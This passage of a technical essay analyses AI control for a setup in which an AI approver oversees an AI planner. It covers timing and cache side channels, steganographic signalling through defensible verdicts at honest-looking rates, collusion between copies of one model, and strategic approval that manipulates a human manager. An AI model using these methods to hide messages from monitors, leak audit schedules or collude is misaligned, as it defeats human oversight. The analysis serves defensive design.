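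If 1% of honest decisions take longer than 10 seconds, the company loses about five proposals a day under this rule. The company could extend the deadline to 30 seconds, but then every answer would take 30 seconds. If a planner can slow the approver down by submitting many long proposals, it could also use up the time available for everyone else's proposals.

An honest approver can still leak information by missing deadlines. If it thinks longer about whichever warehouse is next to be audited, most timeouts will involve that warehouse, and the planner will see unexplained rejections there. The fixed release time limits this leak to one bit per answer, but the answers can still depend on the audit schedule.

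### The Naval Research Laboratory's pump

Kang and Moskowitz wanted a link that was faster than one with fixed release times and more reliable than one with no replies. Their pump, designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, passes messages from a low system to a high one and returns only acknowledgements. Each low message goes into a buffer with room for $n$ messages, where a trusted component acknowledges it, so the low system does not normally observe how quickly the high system responds.

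The pump is vulnerable when its buffer is full. A compromised high system can stop taking messages until the buffer fills, and then each acknowledgement has to wait until the high system removes a message. The high system can pass information by choosing how long each wait lasts. In a pump without further protection, the capacity of this channel is at most $1/O$ bits per clock tick, where $O$ is the shortest time an acknowledgement can take, in ticks.

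The pump therefore adds a random delay to each acknowledgement. It adjusts the average delay so that the low system sends about as fast as the high system has worked over its last $m$ responses. The buffer then rarely fills. This slows honest users very little, because the high system would have set the pace anyway. The random delay follows an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. If the delays were spread evenly up to some limit, the high system could wait past that limit, and the receiver would know that the delay was deliberate.

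To signal through this pump, the high system could respond quickly $m$ times to bring the average down, stall to fill the buffer, and then send one symbol. Kang and Moskowitz estimate that, if $m$ is at least $n$, attacks of this sort can achieve no more than

$$C\le\frac{1}{nO}\text{ bits per tick}$$

If $O$ is 10 milliseconds and the buffer holds 100 messages, the bound drops from 100 bits a second to 1. The argument is not a complete proof, because for an attack that changes only the average delay, it relies on the authors' judgement that the signal would be too noisy or too slow to carry more.

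A later analysis, *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (2011), published in a journal issue of February 2012, derives an upper bound for certain situations using directed information. If $X_t$ is the high system's $t$-th choice and $Y_t$ the timing of the $t$-th acknowledgement, the directed information over $k$ acknowledgements is

$$I(X^k\to Y^k)=\sum_{t=1}^{k}I(X_1,\dots,X_t;\,Y_t\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1})$$

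Each term measures what a new acknowledgement reveals about the choices made so far, beyond what earlier acknowledgements revealed. This suits the pump because its delays depend on its history. The analysis also describes a working attack. If the random delays have a maximum, the attack can send information at a steady rate for as long as the pump runs. If they have no maximum, it can send only a finite number of bits, so its long-run rate is zero.

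Kang and Moskowitz admit that a real pump needs a time-out so that no acknowledgement is delayed forever, so in practice the delay will have a maximum. Even a leak of finitely many bits may include the three that identify the next audit.

The pump is also a poor fit for an approver. It can acknowledge a proposal before the approver reads it, because the acknowledgement means only that the proposal arrived, but a verdict has to wait until the approver has read the proposal. If the verdicts went only to the actor, the company could use a pump to confirm delivery, but not to return the verdicts.

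### Fuzzy clocks

Another approach leaves the delays alone and makes them harder to measure. Hu, an engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation, developed a set of techniques called fuzzy time for a secure kernel on the company's VAX computers. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* explains the attack that fuzzy time was meant to stop. Several processors share one connection to memory. One processor sends a 1 by flooding the connection with requests for a millisecond, or a 0 by leaving it idle for the same time. Another processor reads the bits, at 1,000 a second, by timing its own requests.

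With fuzzy time, the kernel holds back all events a program could use as a clock and delivers them together at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. The receiver then gets 50 signals a second instead of 1,000. The sender also can't tell when the receiver's intervals begin, so the two have trouble staying synchronised.

Hu's team built its own attack and reported less than 10 bits a second. Gray points out that a better attack might be faster. He tried to calculate the channel's capacity but failed, because even a tenth of a second gives the sender 100 separate choices, and so $2^{100}$ possible signals to compare. Trostle (1993) analysed a model of the system and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits a second, five times the figure from Hu's team.

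The kernel's designers reported that fuzzy time used only 5–6% of processor capacity, but Gray notes that they said nothing about slower responses. Programs also lose an accurate clock, and the method needs so many random numbers that the designers settled for a lower-quality generator. Gray's alternative switches all processors at random between secure and insecure use of the shared connection. A system designer chooses how often each mode applies, which sets an exact trade-off between speed and the covert channel's capacity.

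Fuzzy time would help the company very little. It works on the VAX because the signals follow one another closely, so a clock that ticks 20 times less often cuts the number of signals by a factor of 20. The planner's answers come minutes apart, so a coarser clock only reduces the number of distinguishable delays. Moving from 10 to 20 milliseconds removes about 1 bit of the 11. The company would also have to keep the planner away from every other clock, including those on outside websites. Gray's idea doesn't transfer well either. If the gateway applied the fixed 10-second delay to nine answers in ten, chosen at random, the rest could still carry about 1 bit of timing information per answer, averaged over all the answers.

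### Predicting the answer time

Fixed release is slow if most answers take one second and a few take ten. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposes a gateway that predicts when each answer will be ready. It releases answers at the predicted times, and if one isn't ready, it switches to a slower schedule. Timing leaks information only when a prediction is wrong. The method treats the program as a black box, so it suits a language model whose running time nobody can analyse. *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers) extends it to systems that respond to users' requests.

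Suppose the company's gateway first predicts 1.25 seconds, doubles the prediction to 2.5, 5 and finally 10 seconds whenever an answer is late, and never goes back down. The timing of a whole day's answers is then fully described by when the prediction rose and by how much. For 500 answers there are

$$\binom{503}{3}\approx 21\text{ million}$$

possibilities, so the timing can carry at most 24.3 bits, compared with nearly 5,000 without the gateway. Doubling the number of answers adds only 3 bits. This is the same kind of counting that made rare rejections valuable for protecting test data.

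If the gateway starts again at 1.25 seconds every morning, the approver gets another 24 bits each day. The scheme also doesn't help with the audit, because the first answer can arrive at any of four times with either verdict, and those eight outcomes are exactly enough to identify one of eight audits.

Wei and colleagues found a similar problem in real programs. They had three guesses at which of 200 websites a Chrome browser had loaded, based only on the loading time. Predictive mitigation reduced their average success rate to 10.7%, but they could still identify nearly 9% of the sites more than 90% of the time. Most of these sites had loading times close to a point where the prediction doubles. Some sites became easier to identify than with no defence, and it was hard to tell in advance which ones.

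Fuzzy clocks were just as uneven. One setting cut the attacker's success rate from 56.5% to 17% for a network-analysis program but left it at 41.5% for the browser. An average can therefore look reassuring while a particular secret has almost no protection. Wei and colleagues count at least 40 papers that set this timing channel aside, generally on the assumption that predictive mitigation had dealt with it.

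### What language-model services reveal through time and length

Language models leak information through timing even without deliberate signaling. Many services send a response piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or the moment it arrives. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) used those patterns to identify the topic of a user's prompt on 28 models. The attack often scored above 98% on a measure that rewards finding target conversations and penalizes false alarms. It stayed precise even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic.

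Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), an article about the same attack, lists three earlier attacks from 2024. Weiss and colleagues inferred the length of each token from the size of the encrypted pieces and often reconstructed the response. Carlini and Nasr exploited speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up text generation by an amount that varies with the text. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used timing to learn how many tokens a model had written.

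An approver that returns a single word doesn't send its answer in pieces that the planner could study. But if the approver writes out its reasoning before it decides, a longer delay usually means more reasoning. An honest approver may reason longer about a warehouse that is due to be audited next, and the planner could notice this even if every proposal is approved. Releasing answers at a fixed time hides the difference in delay from the planner, but not from someone who can watch the encrypted traffic between the approver and its model provider, because that traffic never passes through the gateway.

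All these experiments measure accidental leaks. A compromised approver can choose its delays to convey as much information as possible, so the worst-case figure is still 11 bits per answer.

### Timing the approver's cache

The planner may be able to learn the approver's secrets without submitting a proposal. If the two share a cache, a prompt that begins like an earlier one gets a faster response. The planner can then guess how the approver's prompt begins, send that guess, and check whether the response starts unusually quickly. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes a version of this attack by Wu and colleagues in which the attacker times each prompt on a list of plausible ones. In the paper's simulation, text already in the cache takes 5 milliseconds and other text takes 50. If the approver's prompt contains the audit schedule, the planner needs a list of only eight prompts.

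Real differences are smaller and noisier. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 with prompts of 4,096 tokens, of which the first 3,891 matched a simulated victim's. When attacker and victim had separate accounts with the provider, Fahey found no sharing. Both then went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards its customers' requests to providers under its own account, and all three caches leaked:

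- Groq's responses state how much of the prompt came from the cache, and they revealed the victim's text every time.
- Fireworks took 386 milliseconds on average for text in the cache and 428 for other text.
- OpenAI reported cached text in 4.8% of the attacker's requests.

The leaks disappeared when customers supplied their own provider accounts. The providers separated their customers correctly but treated everyone behind OpenRouter as one customer.

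The company has the same problem, because its planner and approver run on one cloud account. The provider has no reason to keep their caches apart, and a gateway that fixes the timing of verdicts doesn't affect requests the planner sends directly to the model. The planner would probably have to repeat each guess. Fahey used 250 pairs of measurements per test, and in one test on Groq, cached text was slower than new text. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that the timing difference is noticeable only when the shared text is long enough, and also depends on the model's size, the system's load and the hardware. Faster processors make the difference smaller.

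*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes a defence that keeps the cache shared but hides its speed. The defence counts how many different continuations people try after the same sensitive opening. Once the count passes a limit, it delays every response to that opening so that the timing resembles that of uncached text. It delays every token by the same amount, because delaying only the first would make the rest arrive in a burst. In tests on three model families, the defence reduced the success rate of three published attacks to nearly that of random guessing.

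Giving users separate caches, the alternative they compared with Mirage, raised the typical wait for a first token by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters, and several-fold on smaller models under heavier load. Mirage avoids most of that delay, but Yan and Zhang don't claim that it hides what the first few guesses reveal. Their defence relies on a secret being long enough to need many guesses, but the planner needs at most seven to find the next audit. The company handles only 500 proposals a day, so it can easily accept the longer wait and give the approver its own account.

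## Signals hidden in defensible decisions

Once the gateway fixes the timing, a compromised approver can signal only through its verdicts. A reviewer may become suspicious if the approver rejects a harmless delivery or approves a reckless one, but not if either verdict would be defensible. In the example, 50 proposals a day are like this, and for each one the approver can choose the verdict that suits its message and still have a good reason for it.

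### The prisoners' problem

Steganography means hiding a message in something that looks ordinary. Its classic formulation is Simmons's *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984). Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter they exchange and will stop the correspondence if anything looks unusual. The prisoners have to hide the plan in letters that look normal to the warden.

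Simmons found that the part of a letter that proves who sent it can also carry a hidden message. Suppose each letter ends with 10 check bits and only one of the 1,024 possible endings is valid. A forger then has one chance in 1,024 of guessing it. If the sender and receiver secretly agree to accept any of eight endings, the choice among them carries 3 bits, but the forger's chance rises to one in 128. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* summarises the general result that $l$ of $r$ authentication bits can become a hidden channel, leaving $r-l$ for authentication. The visible text stays the same, and detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher behind it.

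A borderline proposal also has more than one acceptable answer, so the choice can carry a message. In 1998 Cachin proposed a way to measure how well such a message is hidden. Let $P_H(x)$ be the probability that an honest approver gives the sequence of answers $x$, and $P_A(x)$ the probability that an approver sending hidden messages gives it. The distance between the two is their relative entropy:

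$$D(P_H\|P_A)=\sum_x P_H(x)\log_2\frac{P_H(x)}{P_A(x)}$$

Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, explains how this distance limits anyone who tries to detect the messages. If an inspector wrongly accuses an honest approver with probability $\alpha$ and misses a compromised one with probability $\beta$, then

$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\le D(P_H\|P_A)$$

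When the distance is zero, the steganography is perfectly secure. The inequality then implies $\alpha=1-\beta$, so the inspector accuses honest and compromised approvers equally often and does no better than guessing.

Cachin's measure applies to whole sequences of answers, so an approver can be far from honest by this measure even if its answer to every proposal is defensible, and only someone who compares many decisions could notice.

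### What 50 borderline cases can carry

If the approver uses each borderline case to send one bit, it can send 50 bits a day. But suppose an honest approver rejects 20% of these cases. Those 10 rejections, plus 15 in clear cases, make up the company's 25 daily rejections. A message with equal numbers of ones and zeros would raise borderline rejections to 25 and the daily total to about 40. An inspector who knew which cases were borderline could flag any day with 18 or more rejections among them. This test would wrongly flag an honest approver on fewer than 1% of days and miss the compromised one on fewer than 2%.

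A careful approver can avoid this by rejecting borderline proposals at the same 20% rate as an honest one. It first encrypts the message and treats the result as a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It approves the first borderline proposal if the number is below 0.8 and rejects it otherwise. After an approval, the planner knows that the number is below 0.8. The approver then divides that range in the same proportions, approving the next proposal if the number is below 0.64 and rejecting it otherwise. Each answer narrows the range further, and each has exactly a 20% chance of being a rejection.

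An approval conveys 0.32 bits in this way and a rejection 2.32 bits, for an average of 0.72 bits per case, or 36 bits a day. This average is the entropy of the honest answers, and no perfectly hidden signal can carry more. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that practical schemes can approach this limit by using longer blocks of output. At that rate, the key takes about three and a half days to send, and the choice of next audit takes at least two hours on average.

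The planner can also raise the limit by submitting more borderline proposals. With 200 a day, the answers could carry 144 bits. Rejections would also rise, but they would have an innocent explanation because the proposals really would be borderline. The company should track how many borderline proposals the planner submits as well as how many the approver rejects.

### The square root law

The 36-bit figure assumes that the approver imitates honest answers perfectly. Matching the overall 80 to 20 split may not be enough. If an honest approver rejects more borderline moves in December, or after a recent mistake, a compromised one has to do the same, or an inspector with enough records can find the difference.

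A small flaw in the imitation greatly reduces how much the approver can send over a long period. Suppose it uses $m$ of $n$ borderline cases for its message and answers those as if by fair coin flips. The expected number of rejections rises by $0.3m$. An honest approver's number of rejections has a standard deviation of $0.4\sqrt{n}$, so the increase is $0.75\,m/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. If the message grows in proportion to the number of cases, the increase eventually stands out, however small the proportion. It stays hidden only if $m$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$.

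Ker proves this for sequences of independent bits. If $m/\sqrt n$ grows without limit, some detector becomes arbitrarily accurate, and if it shrinks to zero, every detector becomes useless. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) extends the proof to sequences in which each element depends on the one before it. These sequences are a closer model of an approver whose decisions depend on what it has just approved.

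The table compares a perfect imitator with a flawed one that keeps the increase to one standard deviation. With an increase of that size, an inspector who sets the threshold halfway between the honest and compromised averages wrongly accuses an honest approver 31% of the time and misses a compromised one just as often.

| Period | Borderline cases | Flawed imitation | Perfect imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
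| One day | 50 | 9 bits | 36 bits |
| 30 days | 1,500 | 52 bits | 1,083 bits |
| One year | 18,250 | 180 bits | 13,175 bits |

A flawed imitator would need about six months to send the key, so replacing the key every month would protect it. The audit remains exposed, because even the flawed imitator can send 3 bits within a day.

The flawed imitator's figures are for one simple method, and a better method could send more. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that without noise, altering about $\sqrt n$ of $n$ elements can hide a message of about $\sqrt n\log n$ bits. The gateway adds no noise, since it delivers every verdict without error.

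*The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) distinguishes the theorem from the rule of thumb, which has been a robust guide to how much people can safely hide. But the law doesn't hold for perfect imitation, where capacity grows in direct proportion to $n$. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises caution about the law because researchers disagree about which hiding methods are realistic. The case for the law is strongest for photographs, since nobody knows exactly how probable each possible photograph is.

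An approver produces the honest answers itself, an advantage that someone hiding a message in a photograph lacks. Before answering, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, including "approve" and "reject", and a compromised model may be able to reproduce those probabilities case by case. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* notes that a sender who can write the cover material can escape the square root law, even when the inspector knows how honest material behaves. The company should therefore assume 36 bits a day, not the smaller figures, unless it has reason to think its approver imitates honest answers badly.

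The inspector's task is also harder than the theorem suggests, because the inspector must combine weak evidence from many decisions, none of which looks wrong by itself. Ker noted in 2010 that researchers had solved only a few special cases of this contest between sender and inspector, and had no good general method for combining the evidence.

### What a shared code requires

The planner can read the message only if it knows the code, including which proposals count as borderline, the honest split and the encryption key. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* shows that the two sides can produce output that looks honest without a secret key, but an observer who knows the method can then extract the hidden bits. If those bits contain the audit schedule, the observer can tell that the approver leaked it.

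von Ahn and Hopper, in *Public-Key Steganography*, explain that two parties with no shared secret cannot hide messages from a warden with unlimited computing power. Against a warden with ordinary computers they can, provided that standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Each party disguises a public key as normal messages, and the two keys let them compute a secret that the warden can't. The planner could hide its key in a single long proposal. The approver's side is much slower, because a typical 256-bit public key would take a week to send at 36 bits a day. Starting a fresh copy of the approver for each proposal would make the exchange harder still, since the approver has to remember its private key throughout.

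Two copies of one model may not need this exchange. They learned the same texts, numbers and associations in training, and any of these can serve as a key if both copies choose the same one. For instance, they might both use the opening of a famous novel, or treat the same answer as the natural way to say yes. Dineen and colleagues found in September 2026 that some frontier agents can also develop a code through practice, with only one bit of success feedback per round.

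If two copies of a model use a code that comes only from training, anyone with a third copy has access to the same knowledge. The company could give that copy the record of verdicts and ask it to find a message. Finding one would be good evidence of a leak, but finding nothing would show little, because the first two copies may have agreed on another code since training.

Ker reports that the square root law holds only if the length of the shared secret grows at least in proportion to that of the message. Otherwise, an inspector can eventually detect even messages within the law's limit. A planner and approver that share only a simple convention can therefore hide less than two that share a long key.

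### Rules, coin tosses and duplicate approvers

A fixed public rule for borderline cases removes the approver's choice and the unpredictability that von Ahn and Hopper's protocols need. The simplest rule is to reject every borderline proposal. The company would then lose the 40 proposals a day that an honest approver would have approved, and total rejections would rise from 25 to 65. Approving every borderline proposal would let through the 10 that an honest approver would have rejected. A more detailed rule, such as approving moves worth less than a certain amount, makes fewer mistakes, but the planner can learn the limit and stay just under it.

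If the approver also decides which cases are borderline, it can approve a proposal by calling it clearly acceptable, or have the rule reject it by calling it borderline. The hidden channel then moves to cases that are nearly clear. There are probably fewer of these, so the channel can carry less information, but it closes only if software can recognise borderline cases from the proposal form.

A random tie-break avoids favouring either answer. The approver tells the gateway that a case is borderline, and the gateway approves it with 80% probability. The planner sees only the verdict, which contains nothing about the approver's secrets. The gateway must make the random choice after the approver has labelled the case, because an approver that knew the outcome in advance could label a case borderline only when the outcome suited its message.

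The tie-break prevents the approver from using its judgement on the cases that most need it. It can also give two identical proposals different answers, which is hard to explain to a warehouse manager. It rewards persistence too, because a planner that changes one pallet and resubmits after a rejection will get its proposal through within two tries 96% of the time.

Duplicate approvers preserve more judgement. Suppose three approvers vote on each proposal and the majority decides. If two are honest and each independently rejects 20% of borderline cases, they split on 32% of them, and the compromised approver's vote matters only in those cases. If it keeps its own rejections at 20%, it can send about 5 bits a day through the final verdicts, down from 36 with a single approver, but it could still leak the audit schedule within a day. The company also has to run three models instead of one,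 and the vote is more lenient. When all three approvers are honest, the majority rejects only about 5 borderline proposals a day instead of 10.

The company could instead check the approver against a second copy. Given the same proposal and random numbers, an exact copy should return the same verdict, so a mismatch suggests that something interfered with one of them. But if the fault is in the model's weights, the copy reproduces the hidden message and the check passes. Using a different model would avoid this problem, but even two uncompromised models disagree on many borderline cases, so a mismatch would not reliably indicate interference.

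### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

A majority vote protects the company only if the approvers don't collude. Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that designers can make collusion unlikely, even among highly capable systems. The table applies the conditions in that argument to the company's planner and single approver.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | In the example |
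|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Two |
| Success despite some refusals | Failure if anyone refuses | Fails if either refuses |
| Similar systems | Different histories and opposed goals | Possibly copies of one model |
| Free communication | Limited communication | Limited in one direction |
| Repeated, visible decisions | Single decisions | 500 visible decisions a day |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little such knowledge | Both know about the approvals |

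The narrow link improves only one of these conditions, and only in one direction. Drexler's design would change most of the others. Several different models would propose answers, others would look for faults, and none would remember earlier questions. If even one critic reported a deception, the plan could fail.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements of capable systems would not collude, so a few examples of arrangements that would collude do not refute the claim. Drexler also accepts that copies of one model may support each other's deceptions, and recommends treating them as a single source of information.

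The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that if twenty systems far more intelligent than people would all gain by cooperating, people shouldn't expect to prevent it. The systems might not even need to communicate, because each could consider what the others are probably like, predict how they would reason, and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. People couldn't join the agreement, because they can't predict the systems nearly as well as the systems predict one another.

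Cooperation of this kind can't reveal the cryptographic key, because a prediction uses only what the planner already knows. But if the planner and the approver share an aim, the planner could submit a harmful proposal that serves it and expect approval. Limiting the bits on the link doesn't prevent this, because the single word "approve" is enough.

The disagreement is partly about how capable the systems are. Yudkowsky could believe that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but he doubted they would be useful enough to protect the world from stronger ones. Drexler thought systems with narrow abilities could help a lot with engineering, planning and finding weaknesses in defences. Neither proved his view. For today's approvers, Drexler's conditions are more practical because a company can change them. The clearest step is to stop using one model for both roles.

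### Why Christiano withdrew the one-bit scheme

Christiano faced the same objection in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, where a questioner assembles a proof from the one-bit results of many separate genies. The questioner releases each genie that gets a valid proof past the filter and destroys the others. Christiano assumed that each genie cares more about its own release than about harming humanity, so it would supply a proof whenever it could.

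A commenter replied that the genies could recognise they were all in similar positions and settle on one plan without contact. For example, genies asked for a short, harmless proof could fail on purpose until the search reached a longer proof containing a harmful message. The questioner would see an ordinary series of noes followed by a yes.

Defenders of the scheme answered that a genie that fails on purpose dies, and nothing later genies do can make up for that. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would gain by cooperating, although each is tempted not to. Here, each genie would be better off if all were honest than if all cooperated to deceive, so the others have nothing to offer it. Christiano added that genies with unrelated goals, such as making paperclips and saving lives, have no common scale for weighing one's sacrifice against another's gain.

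This answer is sound if the genies' preferences are exactly as stated. But one defender doubted they would be, since a genie that took over the world might find a way to undo its punishment. Another participant suggested the genies might commit to cooperating before any of them knew whether it would lose.

Christiano saw a gap in the reasoning by comparing it with Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a person may take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing \$1,000. An accurate predictor has already put \$1 million in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that one. Taking both boxes yields \$1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, but people who take only the closed box generally leave with much more. Christiano rejects the argument for taking both boxes, and the argument that each genie should secure its own release has the same form. Christiano could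 not prove what a rational agent would do in the genies' position, and eventually wrote that the scheme "doesn't work at all", crediting comments by Wei Dai and a user called cousin_it.

The withdrawal did not lead Christiano to accept that collusion is inevitable. *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015) illustrates the worry with a game in which each of two agents can steal a cookie worth 1 point. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 points and the other agent gains 1. Each agent seems to benefit from interfering, but if they meet every day, each can refrain as long as the other does, and both get a cookie daily. Limiting them to one meeting removes that option, but they might still cooperate by reading or simulating each other's reasoning.

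Christiano then argues that the usual way of training neural networks may not produce such agents. The method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly makes small changes to a model that reduce its error on the latest example. Let $B_i$ be the $i$-th example, $f_i$ the model at that point and $\ell$ the penalty for its answer. For any fixed alternative model $f'$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f_i(B_i),B_i)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f'(B_i),B_i)+R_N$$

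where $R_N$ becomes negligible per example as $N$ grows. A model that regularly let the other agent steal cookies would do worse than an alternative that stopped the thefts, so over many examples the guarantee rules it out. The guarantee applies to convex problems, in which small improvements always lead towards the best solution. Training a large language model is not such a problem, and Christiano sets this difficulty aside.

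Even if the guarantee held for the company's approver, it wouldn't cover the borderline cases. If training scores either answer as acceptable, an approver that always approves borderline proposals from another copy of itself scores the same as an honest one. So does an approver that uses its answers to encode the key.

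## Judging influence separately from information

A compromised approver can do harm without revealing any secret. For example, it could approve every purchase from a favoured supplier, and the planner would learn nothing about the key or the next audit. Influence means changing what another system does or becomes. Training the planner on verdicts can also change it, but an approver can have a great deal of influence just through single decisions.

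The clearest case is an actor that automatically carries out whatever the approver approves. If the approver approves everything, its answers are predictable and so carry 0 bits of information, yet every bad proposal goes ahead. No limit on information leakage would prevent this. A person who treats the answers as advice should be harder to influence, but economists have shown that even a perfectly rational person who knows the adviser's motives can be influenced.

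### Twice the purchases from a third of the information

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run, but the judge knows the choice, and the prosecutor must report the result truthfully.

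The company could face the same situation. Suppose the planner proposes 100 purchases from new suppliers each month, of which 30 would turn out well. A manager makes the final decision and buys only if a purchase has at least a 50% chance of turning out well. The approver can tell good purchases from bad ones, and the manager knows the approver's rule.

Without an approver, the manager buys nothing, because 30% is too low. An honest approver approves the 30 good purchases and rejects the rest, so the manager makes those 30. A strategic approver that wants as many purchases as possible approves the 30 good ones and a random 30 of the 70 bad ones. After an approval, the chance of a good purchase is $30/60=50\%$, so the manager still buys. The manager makes 60 purchases, despite knowing that only 30 of the 100 are good and that the approver wants more purchases.

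The strategic approver achieves this with less information. The honest approver's answers remove all uncertainty about each purchase, which is $H(0.3)=0.88$ bits. The strategic approver's rejections also remove all of it, but its approvals leave the manager as unsure as before a fair coin flip. Its answers therefore convey

$$H(0.3)-0.6\times 1-0.4\times 0=0.28\text{ bits}$$

No rule could lead to more than 60 purchases, because at least half of them must be good and there are only 30 good ones. In general, if a share $p$ of proposals is good and the actor requires at least a chance $t$ that a proposal is good, the approver can get at most a share $p/t$ of all proposals carried out.

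The manager makes no more correct decisions with the strategic approver than by buying nothing. Buying nothing would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the strategic approver, the manager is right about all 30 good purchases and 40 of the 70 bad ones, which is also 70. An inspector who checked only rejections would miss the 30 bad purchases that the approver lets through, because every rejection is correct.

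At exactly 50%, the manager is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent person does what the adviser wants. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that this assumption usually doesn't change the result. Here, if the approver approved 29 bad purchases instead of 30, the manager would prefer to buy.

### Why two answers are enough

One might expect an approver that could write long reports to have more influence than one limited to two words. Against a rational manager with two options, it doesn't. Kamenica and Gentzkow's proof takes any set of reports and replaces it with two answers:

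1. Sort the reports into those after which the manager buys and those after which the manager doesn't.
2. Replace every report in the first group with "approve" and every report in the second with "reject".
3. After an approval, the chance of a good purchase is an average of the chances after the reports it replaced. Each of those was at least 50%, so the average is too, and the manager still buys.
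4. By the same reasoning, the manager still doesn't buy after a rejection. Every purchase therefore has the same result as before.

For example, suppose the approver writes glowing reports on 10 purchases, 8 of which are good, and favourable reports on 20 others, 12 of which are good. The manager buys all 30. If the approver writes only "approve" each time, 20 of the 30 approved purchases are good, and the manager still buys them all. The approver has conveyed less information without losing any influence.

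The proof assumes that the manager draws only correct conclusions from what the approver writes. A real manager could be swayed by flattery, pressure or injected instructions, and limiting the approver to two words removes these.

An approval-only interface doesn't protect against the effect of a recommendation itself. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, separately from the effect of the algorithm's predictions. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. Similarly, a manager may find a bad purchase easier to defend if the approver had approved it.

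### Capping the bits

The company could try to limit influence by limiting how much information the answers convey. Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, give a formula for what a strategic adviser can still achieve. In the purchasing example, let $\lambda$ be the share of purchases the approver approves and $r$ the chance that a rejected purchase is good. With a cap of $c$ bits per answer, the approver makes $\lambda$ as large as possible subject to

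$$0.5\lambda+(1-\lambda)r=0.3,\qquad H(0.3)-\lambda H(0.5)-(1-\lambda)H(r)\le c$$

The first condition says that approved and rejected purchases together contain the right number of good ones. The second is the cap. Solving for several caps gives these monthly figures:

| Approver | Bits per answer | Purchases | Bad purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.88 | 30 | 0 |
| Strategic, no cap | 0.28 | 60 | 30 |
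| Strategic, capped at half that | 0.14 | 49 | about 25 |
| Strategic, capped much lower | 0.057 | 30 | 15 |

Halving the information reduces purchases by less than a fifth. To bring purchases back down to 30, the company would have to cap the answers at about one fifteenth of what an honest approver needs, and half the purchases would still be bad. The cap therefore hinders an honest approver far more than a strategic one.

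In Le Treust and Tomala's example, a firm has many projects but can send fewer messages than it has projects. Half the projects are good, and investors want to be at least 7/8 sure of a project before they fund it. With one yes-or-no message per project, the firm can get 57% of them funded. With half as many messages, it could present only half the projects and get 29% funded. If it instead uses each message to recommend a pair of projects, whenever both are good and one time in six when only one is, it gets 33% funded. By coordinating its messages across a very large number of projects, it can approach 52%, so halving the messages reduces its influence by less than a tenth.

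Very tight message limits do restrict influence over an actor that refuses by default. If the number of messages stays the same while the number of projects grows, the firm eventually achieves hardly more than it would by saying nothing. An automatic actor doesn't have this protection, because it carries out all 40 moves in a batch after a single "approve".

### More than two options

A narrow link restricts influence more when the actor has many options. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, study an adviser with a fixed number of possible messages. In one example, a loan officer wants a bank's committee to approve loans but must describe each borrower with one of a few grades. If the committee can choose between two kinds of loan, the officer needs a grade for each kind and another for rejection. With only two grades, fewer borrowers get loans.

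Suppose one of the company's eight warehouses needs a spare part, each is equally likely to be the one, and the manager can send a shipment to any of them or do nothing. The approver knows which warehouse needs the part, but only wants the shipment to go somewhere. Aybas and Turkel's results give the highest chance that the manager sends it:

| Possible messages | Manager must be almost certain | Manager must be 50% sure |
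|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 100% |
| 7 | 75% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

With two messages and a manager who must be almost certain, the approver can name one warehouse and otherwise has to say that the part belongs elsewhere. With four messages and a manager who needs only 50% certainty, the approver can always name a warehouse. It names the right one if that is among the first four, and otherwise picks one of the four at random.

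Aybas and Turkel also prove that going from $k$ messages to $k+1$ can raise the adviser's gain by at most a fraction $2/(k-1)$. A third message can therefore at most triple the gain, and an eleventh can add at most 22%. The early messages matter most, and an approval-only interface allows only two of them.

This protection lasts only one answer. If the planner asks three questions about the same shipment before the manager decides, the approver can send any of eight messages.

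### Whether the approver keeps to its rule

The strategic approver depends on the manager trusting that it rejects 40 of the bad purchases. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the adviser can't depart from the rule it has committed to. They consider this reasonable where a law requires disclosure or others can verify the results, as with drug trials that researchers must register in advance.

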